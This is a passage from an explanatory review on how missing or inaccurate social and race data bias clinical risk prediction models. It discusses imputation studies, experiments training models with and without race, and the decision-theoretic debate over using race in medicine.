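Health records outside the United States have similar gaps. General practitioners in the UK are unlikely to record social facts unless those facts directly affect a patient's care, according to *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care* (2026), and the free text they type does not reach researchers. *Feasibility Assessment of Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Medical Records* (2026) looked for 50 social features in Chinese hospital records and found 25, which on average were only partially recorded. Language models can extract social facts from free text, but only if somebody wrote them down, and *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (2025) found that doctors at Nantes University Hospital in France often had not done so.

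Area-level data are far more complete than individual-level data. In a large database of English general practice records, *Exploring spillover effects following surgical de-implementation* (2026) found area deprivation missing for fewer than 0.2% of patients. This completeness encourages researchers to use area deprivation as a substitute for a patient's own circumstances, which leaves residual confounding.

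Researchers who check models for unfairness seldom compare social groups either. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare AI studies published from 2020 to 2024 and counted the categories each study used to compare groups of patients.

| Category used to compare groups | Share of 73 studies |
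|---|---|
| Any demographic variable | 90% |
| Race or ethnicity | 64% |
| Any socioeconomic variable | 19% |
| Insurance | 8% |
| Income | 7% |
| Education | 7% |

These figures describe subgroup audits, so they don't show how many models used income as an input. The review also included only papers that assessed fairness between groups, and 322 of the 396 records screened did not. So the share of studies that compare rich and poor patients is probably well below 19% in the wider literature.

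### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. If a laboratory drops a tray of blood samples, the lost results are missing completely at random, because the accident had nothing to do with the patients. Excluding those patients makes the sample smaller without biasing it.

Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on information that the record contains. Suppose a clinic offers bone scans only to women over 65 and records everyone's age. Younger women will lack scans, but age fully explains why, and the analyst can take age into account.

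Data are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the missing value itself or on something nobody recorded. A doctor who thinks a patient looks well may skip a blood test without recording why. The untested patients are then healthier than tested patients with otherwise similar records. Social data can go missing in this way too. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) reports that two neighbourhood indices were missing for 5.6% and 7.4% of patients because the health system had no address for them. Some people have no address because they are homeless, so the index may be missing because the patient is deprived.

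Which of the last two mechanisms applies depends on what else is in the record. In the same study, patients of unknown race tended to have conditions that made it hard to answer survey questions. An analyst can adjust for those conditions if the record lists them, but otherwise may not know that there is a problem. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) points out that the recorded data cannot establish which mechanism produced a gap. The analyst therefore has to know how the clinic works.

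Clinical practice can leave different gaps in different groups' health records. Patients with poor insurance or a long journey to hospital may miss check-ups. Doctors following guidelines based on one group's symptoms may not order tests for another, as when they look for the signs of heart disease typical of men in women. Doctors may also record a test only when they expect an abnormal result.

Developers have often ignored these differences. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) cites a 2017 review of 107 risk prediction tools based on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data. A common remedy is to assume that any test the doctor did not order would have come back normal. That is reasonable if doctors order tests for everyone who needs them, but it makes a patient who could not get a test look healthy.

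### Illness that records miss

Missed diagnoses can distort recorded comorbidity as well as the label. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and a doctor has a 40% chance of finding and recording it at each visit. People in group A see a doctor four times, and people in group B once.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 20% | 20% |
| Have diabetes on record | 17% | 8% |
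| Have diabetes, among those with none on record | 3% | 13% |

In the records, diabetes looks less than half as common in group B. A model that adjusts for recorded diabetes will also treat all patients without a recorded diagnosis as equally likely to have the disease, although those in group B are four times as likely to have it. If diabetes raises the risk of death, the model's race term will include some of that extra risk.

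Health records can also be incomplete when patients visit several hospitals. Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, note that poor patients and immigrants are more likely to divide their care between institutions. A tool that identifies diabetics by counting diagnosis codes may find a patient who visited one hospital four times but miss one who visited four hospitals once each. They also discuss a study in which Hispanic patients' records showed fewer connections between diseases, which seemed to imply a lower burden of illness. Language barriers and poor access to care could also explain this pattern.

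Researchers can make the imbalance worse when they clean their data. They often keep only patients who have, for example, a medication record or a minimum period of observation. Acitores Cortina and colleagues (2025) applied 19 such filters to four databases with about 12 million patients. The filters consistently kept more of White patients' data, and in three of the databases Black patients lost the most.

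In a 2022 study included in Razzano's review, Juhn and colleagues looked for a link between incomplete records and model errors. They tested two models that predicted asthma attacks in children at a Mayo Clinic practice in Minnesota, and used the size and value of each child's home to measure the family's socioeconomic status. Among the children used for training, 41% of those in the lowest quarter had no record of how severe their asthma was, compared with 24% of the others. (Razzano describes these figures as missing records, but they concern only asthma severity.) The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, was 1.35 times as high for the lowest quarter as for the rest in one model and 1.25 times as high in the other.

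The test data included only 15 children from the poorest quarter, eight of whom had an attack. The first model correctly identified three of the eight. If it had identified one more, the ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to about 1.2. The study also could not show that missing data caused the errors, because poorer children's asthma might be harder to predict for other reasons.

Researchers can isolate the effect of missing data by deleting data deliberately. Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues did this in a study published in January 2023, which Getzen and Long explained to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They deleted varying amounts of information from real health records to imitate different levels of access to care. They removed related entries together, so a patient who lost a diabetes diagnosis could also lose the insulin prescription that might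 have revealed it. Models trained on the incomplete records predicted poorly for patients with less access, and predictions of diabetes and hypertension worsened more for Black patients than for White patients. Earlier methods had underestimated the harm because they deleted entries independently. The result depends on how closely the deletions match real gaps, and it may not hold for every model. In one emergency triage setting, gaps in patients' recorded medical problems had little effect on accuracy, and affected predictions for White patients slightly more than those for Black patients.

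### How often intensive care staff take measurements

Poor access should matter less once a patient is in intensive care, where staff monitor everyone closely. MIMIC-III, a public database widely used in machine learning research, covers more than 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, studied 23,426 of them and adjusted for severity of illness and other characteristics.

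In the first 24 hours, staff recorded blood pressure an average of 34.2 times for White patients, 32.8 times for Black patients and 32.4 times for Hispanic patients. Heart rate followed the same pattern. These differences of about 4% to 5% are too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but a doctor would hardly notice them. The frequency of laboratory tests did not differ consistently between groups, although staff measured hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, about 10% less often for Black and Hispanic patients.

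Small differences in how often patients are measured could still influence a model, because measurement frequency is informative. Shi and colleagues predicted death in the next 12 hours with an AUC of 0.76 using only the number of measurements and the gaps between them. A model that used the results had an AUC of 0.85. Staff check a patient more often when they are worried, so a model can learn to treat frequent checks as a sign of danger. If staff check Black patients less often than equally sick patients of other races, such a model may underestimate Black patients' risk.

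Jeanselme and colleagues found similar differences among 36,296 patients in the same database, without adjusting for severity. Black patients averaged 5.2 test orders on the first day, compared with 5.9 for everyone else. Publicly insured patients averaged 5.7, compared with 6.1 for the privately insured. The groups received about the same variety of tests, so they differed mainly in how recent their results were. Some of these gaps may be medically justified. Patients who died averaged 7.6 orders and survivors 5.7, which suggests that doctors tested sicker patients more.

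### Filling in the gaps

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. Jeanselme and colleagues compared four imputation methods on the MIMIC-III patients. They used each method to prepare laboratory data for the same kind of model, which predicted who would die within the following week.

| Method | How it handles a missing value | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Uses the middle value for all patients | 0.748 |
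| MICE | Estimates the value ten times from the patient's other data | 0.742 |
| Group MICE | Does the same, but also uses the patient's group | 0.738 |
| Group MICE with flags | Also tells the model which values were missing | 0.786 |

The two models differed only in whether they used MICE or Group MICE to fill in missing data, and a developer comparing only their AUCs would have no reason to prefer either. But if a hospital gave extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would receive half as much priority with Group MICE as with MICE. The racial gap in the false-negative rate, the share of high-risk patients who miss out, would double. Group MICE did give better results for publicly insured patients, who are also a disadvantaged group.

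These results are surprising because textbooks recommend adding variables such as group membership to make the "missing at random" assumption more plausible. Jeanselme and colleagues tested when this advice works, using simulated populations of 10,100 people. About 100 people in each belonged to a minority in whom the disease presented differently. When the minority lacked data because of poor access to care, their AUC was about 0.1 higher with Group MICE than with MICE. When the data were missing because guidelines had been designed for the majority, MICE was better. The overall AUC barely changed in either case, since the minority was only 1% of the population.

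The simulation used an extreme imbalance, and the hospital results come from one database, so neither shows which method will be fairest elsewhere. The practical advice is to try several methods and compare the errors in each group.

### Errors and delays in recorded race

Most records have more complete data on race than on income, but race is still often missing. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their answers in Census Bureau surveys. The health records had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of the patients. This share ranged from 17.7% among White patients to 39.1% among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and was 35.2% among Asian patients. In a comparable linked database in the UK, 18.3% of patients had no ethnicity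 code in 2023.

Among the US patients with race in both their health record and the census data, 8.0% had a different category in each. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the practices' forms. About 125,000 patients had one race in their health record but more than one in the census data, and 86% of them attended large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients. Those practices probably offered no way to choose two races. Similarly, ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the patients who were Hispanic in the census data but not in their health record.

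These errors can hide a difference in health. According to the health records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Pacific Islander patients than among White patients, a gap that could be due to chance. When race came from the census instead, the gap was 5.5 points. It widened partly because the census data added patients whose race was missing from the health records, and among them diabetes was less common in White patients (7.1%) than in Pacific Islander patients (13.0%).

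Ouyang and colleagues do not assume the census is correct. Among 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and a similar Census Bureau survey at about the same time, 5.1% were recorded in different categories. One person usually answers for a whole household, so some answers are not the patient's own. An audit that depends on a gap of a point or two between small groups is therefore fragile even with the best available race data.

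Accurate categories can still be too broad. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva et al., 2023) compared how well risk scores performed across 26 finer groups in about 418,000 emergency department visits. Performance often varied more within a broad category, such as Asian, than between broad categories. A hospital could therefore find similar error rates for Asian and White patients even if its model worked badly for Vietnamese patients. Researchers also define the categories differently. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 algorithmic fairness papers that found 14 racial classification schemes, none of which matched the US census.

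Race data can also become available too late to be useful. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults from the primary care registry that Ouyang and colleagues used, all of whom eventually had a recorded race. For 73% of them it reached the registry late, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. Part of the delay was the time practices took to send their data, but anyone using the registry for an audit would still have had to wait.

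They then reconstructed what an analyst would have seen immediately after the first quarter of 2018, when 41% of the relevant patients still had no recorded race. Patients with late data were older and sicker and made more visits, so the early figures made most groups look healthier than they were. The share of Hispanic patients who had received a standard diabetes test, for example, was 5.6 points too low. Comparisons between groups were more accurate nationally than locally, because errors in the same direction partly cancel at the national level. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than five points. For individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

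Analysts sometimes estimate missing race from a patient's name and address, but Gosciak and colleagues found that this did not reliably reduce the errors. The method is especially weak for Pacific Islander patients because many versions of it use the Census Bureau's 2010 surname tables, which combine Pacific Islanders with Asian people even though the federal standard had separated the two groups thirteen years earlier.

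Governments have begun to require more reporting by race without requiring faster or more consistent recording. In 2025, California hospitals had to submit their first annual equity reports, which break down outcomes by race. Under federal rules as of early 2025, states would have to break down core Medicaid quality measures by race from 2027. Gosciak and colleagues found no widespread requirement for health care organisations to record race promptly or in a standard form, so a state could meet its deadline with figures that omit many of its sickest patients.

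## Experiments that train the same model with and without race

Race is recorded more often than income or schooling, so researchers can test what it adds to a model. They train the model twice on the same patients, once with recorded race as an input and once without, and compare the predictions. The comparison shows how much race helps predict the label when the model has the other inputs. It can't show why race helps, because the race term combines the effects of any missing factors that are correlated with race.

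Three studies that trained the same model with and without race reached different conclusions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) predicted which emergency patients a Boston hospital would admit, and advised caution about using race. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) predicted whether cancer would return after surgery, and warned against simply leaving race out. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) predicted who would develop colorectal cancer, and found that including race compensated for poor data on family history.

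| | Licoppe and colleagues | Khor and colleagues | Zink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 376,211 emergency visits | 4,230 surgical patients | 77,836 adults |
| Label | Admission to hospital | Recurrence within 3 years | New cancer within 10 years |
| AUC without race | 0.838 | 0.75 | 0.606 |
| AUC with race | 0.839 | 0.75 | 0.613 |
| Black patients flagged once race is added | Fewer | More | More |

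Including race barely improved the AUC in any of these experiments. A race term mostly raises or lowers the scores of all patients in a group together, which leaves their order within the group unchanged. It changes only how patients rank against those in other groups, and a shift of a few points reverses few of those rankings.

### Predicting a hospital's decisions

Licoppe and colleagues trained two neural networks on records of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 2011 to 2019. Both received what staff know soon after a patient arrives: age, sex, time and manner of arrival, vital signs, an urgency score and the wording of the main complaint. Neither received income, education, insurance or medical history. Networks trained on identical data can still differ by chance, so the researchers gave both the same starting values and the same batches of patients, and averaged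 results over 50 repetitions.

For each visit, they subtracted the prediction made without race from the prediction made with it. The table shows the average change in percentage points and the share of visits that ended in admission.

| Recorded group | Admitted | Original data | Groups made equal in size | Race labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
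| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

In the original data, adding race to the model raised predictions for White patients, whom the hospital had admitted most often, and lowered them for everyone else. The total number of predicted admissions stayed about the same.

The researchers then duplicated visits from the smaller groups until all five were equal in size. Without race, a model's predictions fall between the groups' admission rates. White patients account for 58.5% of the original visits, which moves those predictions towards their rate. Equalizing the groups moved the predictions closer to the other groups' rates, so adding race made a bigger difference for White patients and a smaller one for everyone else. When the researchers shuffled the race labels before generating predictions, the changes nearly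 disappeared, which confirms that the model was responding to the race entry.

The shifts for White, Black and Hispanic patients are large by the paper's measure, Cohen's d, which is a difference in averages divided by a standard deviation. Values beyond 0.8 in either direction are conventionally considered large. In the original data, d was 1.00 for White patients, −1.23 for Black patients and −1.35 for Hispanic patients. Dividing each group's shift by its d gives standard deviations between 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points.

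Patients' risks vary far more than that. If a well-calibrated model has an AUC of 0.84 and the hospital admits 37% of patients, the model's predictions should have a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, assuming that the log-odds of admission follow bell curves. Against that spread, even the five-point shift for Hispanic patients has a d of only 0.18, which counts as small. The paper describes its divisor only as the "pooled standard deviation". This may be the standard deviation of the changes themselves, in which case d shows how consistently race moved a group's predictions in one direction, but little about how far it moved them.

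The abstract also contains errors on this point. It pairs the shifts from the equal-sized groups with the effect sizes from the original data, and swaps the shifts for Asian and Other patients. It then repeats two of the effect sizes as if they were percentages.

A small average shift can still change decisions for patients near the threshold. Adding race cut the model's sensitivity from 0.535 to 0.432 for Black patients and from 0.489 to 0.389 for Hispanic patients. Sensitivity rose slightly for White patients, from 0.647 to 0.654. Specificity, the share of non-cases that the model correctly leaves unflagged, rose from 0.886 to 0.929 for Black patients and from 0.899 to 0.943 for Hispanic patients. Among the 25,073 test visits by Black patients, the model with race flagged about 735 fewer of the visits that ended in admission and about 774 fewer of those that did not, so its accuracy for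 Black patients was almost unchanged.

Licoppe and colleagues infer that models with race may underestimate Black and Hispanic patients' need for admission. But the label is the hospital's past admission decision, which may differ from what the patient needed. If doctors sent home Black patients who should have stayed, the model with race learned to repeat the mistake, and the lost sensitivity is a warning. If instead Black patients were less ill than other patients with the same triage data, in ways the data do not show, the model without race overestimated their need and the model with race corrected the error.

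Another possible explanation is that the hospital admitted some White patients unnecessarily. Some patients may also have refused a bed because they lacked insurance or couldn't take time off work, and the paper notes that the data don't record whether the doctor or the patient made the decision. White patients may also have had more chronic illness, which wasn't an input to either model. Data on deaths and return visits among the patients sent home would help distinguish these explanations, because patients discharged wrongly should do worse than others with similar triage data.

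Removing race as a predictor would not correct a biased label. The model without race was trained on the same admission decisions, and it still detected 65% of White patients' admissions but only 54% of Black patients'.

### Predicting the return of a cancer

Khor and colleagues studied patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. Predicting recurrence could help doctors decide how closely to follow each patient. Missing a recurrence does much more harm than an unnecessary test, so the researchers set a low threshold of 5% predicted risk.

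The study compared four modeling approaches. The first left race out. The second included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The third let race change the effect of every other input, and the fourth fitted a separate model for each racial group.

The model without race was almost perfectly calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for Black patients, whose calibration slope was 1.51 (1 is ideal). A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close together, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Including race lowered the slope to 1.09. The two more elaborate approaches did worse overall, probably because some groups had too few patients. When race could change the effect of every input, the slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58, meaning that predictions were much too extreme.

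The next table compares the first two models at the 5% threshold. Each arrow runs from the model without race to the model with it. Net benefit is a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column shows what doctors would achieve by following everyone closely.

| Group | Recurrences missed | False-positive rate | Net benefit | Net benefit, follow everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 | 50.5 |
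| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 | 62.3 |
| All | 7.2% → 7.3% | 68.2% → 69.9% | 65.4 → 64.6 | 59.8 |

This is the reverse of the Boston pattern. Including race increased predicted risk for the three minority groups, so the model missed fewer of their recurrences and produced more false alarms. When the percentages are converted to approximate numbers of people, the model with race caught nine or ten more recurrences among minority patients, missed about ten more among White patients, and produced around 65 more false alarms in total.

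Those extra false alarms help explain why the model with race had lower net benefit overall and for Black patients. Its net benefit was higher for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but for Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have been better than using either model. The differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

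Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. They measure unfairness as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, which can shrink because the best-served group does worse. The gap in AUC narrowed from 0.073 to 0.047 because the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76, while no other group's AUC improved. The gap in false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points. The study's best evidence for including race is therefore the calibration for Black patients and the more even distribution of missed recurrences, though the confidence intervals for missed recurrences overlap widely.

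Cancer recurrence is a better label than the one used in Boston because it is a fact about the patient. The researchers still had to infer recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, so they could have missed some. All the patients belonged to one insured health system, so differences in access to care should be smaller than in the country as a whole.

### Correcting for a badly recorded input

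Zink and colleagues examined a more specific use for race. Doctors routinely ask whether a patient's relatives have had cancer, and earlier studies had found that White patients' records of this family history were more reliable. The researchers used data from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited most of its participants at community health centres in twelve southeastern states. The data included 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults with no history of colorectal cancer.

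Over ten years, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of White participants developed the cancer. Yet fewer Black participants had reported a family history of it (5.9%, against 8.4% of White participants), and more had said they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants, but the odds ratio among Black participants was 0.98, so their reported family history did not help predict their risk.

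The researchers then fitted two models, one with race and one without, using the inputs of a standard risk calculator, including age, screening history, smoking and diet. The model without race had a single odds ratio for family history, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also made no distinction by race among people who reported no family history, although the Black participants in that group had higher odds of cancer.

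The second model added two terms. One multiplied the odds for all Black participants by 1.38, which raised the predictions for those who reported no family history. The other multiplied the effect of family history by 0.56 for Black participants. A reported family history therefore multiplied a White participant's odds by 1.80 and a Black participant's by 1.80 × 0.56, or about 1.0, so the model gave the same answer much less weight for Black participants.

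Unreported family histories can't explain the whole difference. Suppose that 10% of people have a family history, that it multiplies their risk by 1.8, and that half of them don't report it. Those who report it still have 1.8 times the usual risk. Those who report none include a few people at higher risk, which raises their average risk by only about 4%, so the apparent ratio falls from 1.80 to 1.73. For the ratio to be close to 1, some people who report a family history must be mistaken, perhaps about which cancer a relative had, or something must offset their extra risk. Zink and colleagues accept that several kinds of misreporting may contribute. Chance may also contribute, since the confidence interval for Black participants in the second model is 0.75 to 1.34.

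The race terms correct the model's predictions, whatever the cause. Without race, the model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and including race improved calibration for both. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample and had more cancer, but without race in the model they made up only 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk. Including race raised that share to 74.4%. A clinic that used the predictions to choose whom to screen would therefore screen more Black patients if the model included race.

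The result also held when the researchers added education, household income and health insurance, so these variables do not explain why family history predicted cancer only in White participants. They may still account for part of the separate 1.38 term, which the paper attributes to several factors, including access to care and the environment.

Neither model ranked people well, with AUCs only a little above 0.6. Race is also a crude measure of how reliable an answer is, because the model gives less weight to a Black participant's family history even when she knows what her mother died of. Better questions, or records linked between relatives, would fix the family history data directly.

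### The argument from decision theory

In all three studies, adding race moved each group's predictions towards the outcomes recorded for that group. Whether patients benefit depends on what those outcomes measure and what doctors do with the predictions. The economist Charles Manski makes the most general case for using race in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), where he concludes that race-free assessment would harm patients of all races.

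The argument starts with a doctor who wants the best result for each patient. She knows some facts about the patient, x, and uses the average risk among patients who share x. If she also knows another fact, z, she can use the average risk among patients who share both. Because she can always ignore z, the best result she can achieve with it is at least as good as the best without it, and it is better if z changes the right choice for some patients. This is true of any z that helps to predict the illness, including race.

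For example, in the invented groups whose risks differed only because of income, a model with race predicted 12% for group A and 16% for group B, while a model with neither race nor income predicted 14% for everyone. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 15%. A doctor using the model with race would treat group B, while a doctor using the other model would treat nobody. If treating someone who will fall ill is worth 1 unit, a 15% threshold implies that treating anyone does 0.15 units of harm. Treating 100 people in group B then brings 16 units of benefit and 15 units of harm, so using race gains only 1 unit per 100 people treated.

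Manski answers four objections to using race as a predictor. The first is that race is a social category, not a biological one. He replies that a doctor can use a mother's breast cancer to predict her daughter's risk without knowing how much of the link comes from shared genes and how much from a shared environment. The second is that a formula should use race only if race causes the illness, and he replies that prediction needs only an association. The third is that race-based formulas increase inequality. Manski answers that a doctor who does the best for every patient is acting fairly. The fourth is that many patients find the practice offensive. He calls their fear understandable but knows of no research on how many people object, or whether they would still object if using race improved their care.

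Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, extend the argument to a society in which racism has already damaged some people's health. Their model has two periods. In the first, unequal conditions make some patients sicker, and prevention can reduce the harm. In the second, a doctor sees the patients in their resulting state of health. They conclude that the doctor should still use every available predictor, and that efforts to remove the inequality belong in the first period. They add that better measures of ancestry or deprivation could make race unnecessary, but that even a poorly defined race variable helps until those measures are available.

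The proof assumes that the predictions are accurate, that the label represents what matters to the patient, and that treating one patient takes nothing from another. The Boston model may not meet the assumption about the label. Manski recognises this problem and quotes advice from Obermeyer's group that developers should focus on what an algorithm predicts, because a biased label produces a biased algorithm whatever the inputs.

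The choice of inputs can still reduce or worsen such bias. In the invented example of missed diagnoses, the records showed the illness in 12% of group A and 10% of group B, although B was sicker. If the groups were the same size, a model without race would predict 11% for everyone, while a model with race would predict 10% for group B, even further below the true rate of 20%. Adding race would make the model better at predicting diagnoses but worse at finding sick people in group B, where doctors miss the most cases.

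### How much the decisions improve

Even if using race can only help, the benefit may be small. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) estimated this benefit for three established formulas that include race. The researchers produced race-free predictions by averaging each formula's results over the racial mix of people who were otherwise alike, then counted how many decisions changed. Net benefit is given per 10,000 people, and one unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it.

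| Disease | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are small, at most 17 units per 10,000 for any racial group, even though the race-free predictions were badly calibrated for some groups. Most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that a shift of a point or two doesn't change their treatment. The people whose decisions change are close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment nearly balance, so the wrong decision leaves them only slightly worse off.

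The researchers assumed that the formulas with race were accurate, which favours including race. They also assumed that treatment was equally valuable to every group. If its value differs between groups, race could matter more. A gain of 2 units per 10,000 people could still add up to a large total across a country.

Race becomes more useful when there is not enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. If only the quarter of people at highest cardiovascular risk could get statins, the cut-off would be a risk of about 12%, above the 7.5% at which the drugs become worthwhile. A wrong decision at 12% therefore denies treatment to someone who would clearly benefit. Using race would then gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, compared with about 533 from the race-free model.

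*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint, avoided the averaging shortcut by fitting models directly to survey data from about 18,000 American adults. Among Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1% based on age and body mass index, about 2% had diabetes. Screening is worthwhile above a 1.5% risk, so the race-free model would wrongly have excluded them from screening. It remained miscalibrated even with income, insurance, food security, family history and several other measures added.

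Even so, 97% of Black, 96% of Hispanic, 93% of White and 84% of Asian adults received the same screening decision with or without race. If a screening costs $100, using race was worth about $1.50 per person on average and nearly $8 per Asian adult, but almost nothing for Black and Hispanic adults. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical benefit may not justify using race when there are important reasons to avoid it, such as losing patients' trust.

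Decisions are less stable in a formula with only a few yes-or-no inputs. UTICalc estimates whether a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection, and recommends taking urine through a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. Its first version had five inputs, including whether the child was Black. A later version replaced race with the length of the fever and any previous infection. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the two versions in 292 children. The recommendation changed for 34 of the 112 Black children, 27 of whom would now have the test. It also changed for 43 of the other 180 children, 35 of whom would now avoid it.

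The gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children fell from 0.44 to 0.14 in the version without race. Expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. Anderson and colleagues infer that fairer predictions don't necessarily produce fairer outcomes. But they based their utilities on medical bills, counting a missed infection as the cost of another emergency visit and about $4 of antibiotics, with nothing added for pain or lasting harm to the child. The sample also contained few infections, and the later version had two new predictors. So the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing race, and it doesn't show that the change made no difference to children's health.

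Another question is how to estimate the effect of removing a small race term. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed from the records of 6,940 patients in the Penn Medicine health system. Over three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event, an odds ratio of about 2.1. After adjustment for age, smoking, blood pressure, medication and type of drug, the odds ratio for Black race was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.27).

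Harris and colleagues kept race in the model, arguing that removing it would underestimate risk by about 3 percentage points for a Black patient at average risk. They calculated this by setting the race coefficient to zero without changing the rest of the formula. The coefficient is 0.11 in the text but 0.132 in the published formula. If they had refitted the model without race, its baseline would have risen, because 59% of the patients were Black. With the formula's coefficient, the remaining underestimate would be only about one point for a Black patient at 30% risk, with a somewhat larger overestimate for other patients. The other inputs might reduce both errors further. The researchers did not fit a model without race, so their study can't show how well one would have worked.

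### Replies to the argument

Critics of race-based formulas often reject the idea that race is just another variable. Manski and colleagues quote a reply by Briggs, who finds it hard to deny that the best decisions use every predictor. But Briggs objects that race stands in for many other things, most of them probably social, and that medicine does not use race without bias. A doctor who sees a race-adjusted number may treat the patient differently in ways the formula's developers never intended. The proof does not cover this, because it assumes the doctor uses race only to improve the prediction.

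Other objections concern effects outside the clinic. The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* reports that the critics Jones and Cerdeña think using race in medicine lends legitimacy to the idea of race. Jones calls it a "pernicious precedent" that encourages people to think race is real. Manski and Mullahy answered that race is needed only until researchers can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. Nobody in this exchange estimates the social harm, so it is hard to weigh against the gains that Coots and colleagues calculated. Those gains are small enough that a modest harm could outweigh them in ordinary screening, though perhaps not when treatment is scarce.

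Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that formulas using race as a proxy for biology have led to unjust and harmful treatment. They recommend a "race-aware" approach, which takes account of structural racism and social determinants of health. Coots and colleagues use the same term differently, for any model with race as an input. The position of Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues conflicts less with Manski's than it appears to, since Manski also expects better social and genetic measures to replace race. They differ over what to do until those measures exist.

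In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) distinguish "polar" predictions, where one result is plainly better for the person, from "non-polar" ones. A candidate for a donor organ wants a high place on the list, so she is worse off if using race moves her down it. A patient deciding whether to take a statin wants an accurate estimate, whether it is high or low. Paulus and Kent think that much of the reluctance to use race comes from applying worries about polar predictions to non-polar ones.

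According to Coots and colleagues, race improves decisions most when treatment is scarce, but using race is also most open to objection in those decisions. In their statin example, including race would give Black patients higher priority. A formula that lowered their priority would be much harder to defend, even if it were equally accurate.

In an article for Inverse, the health economist Anirban Basu separates diagnostic formulas from prognostic ones. Prognostic formulas predict future outcomes, which depend partly on how people are treated in the meantime. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Basu concludes that when such predictions are used to allocate rewards in advance, discrimination is likely to enter them even without race, and including race makes the problem worse. On this view, race is easier to justify in a test for an existing infection than in a formula that allocates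 resources by expected outcomes.

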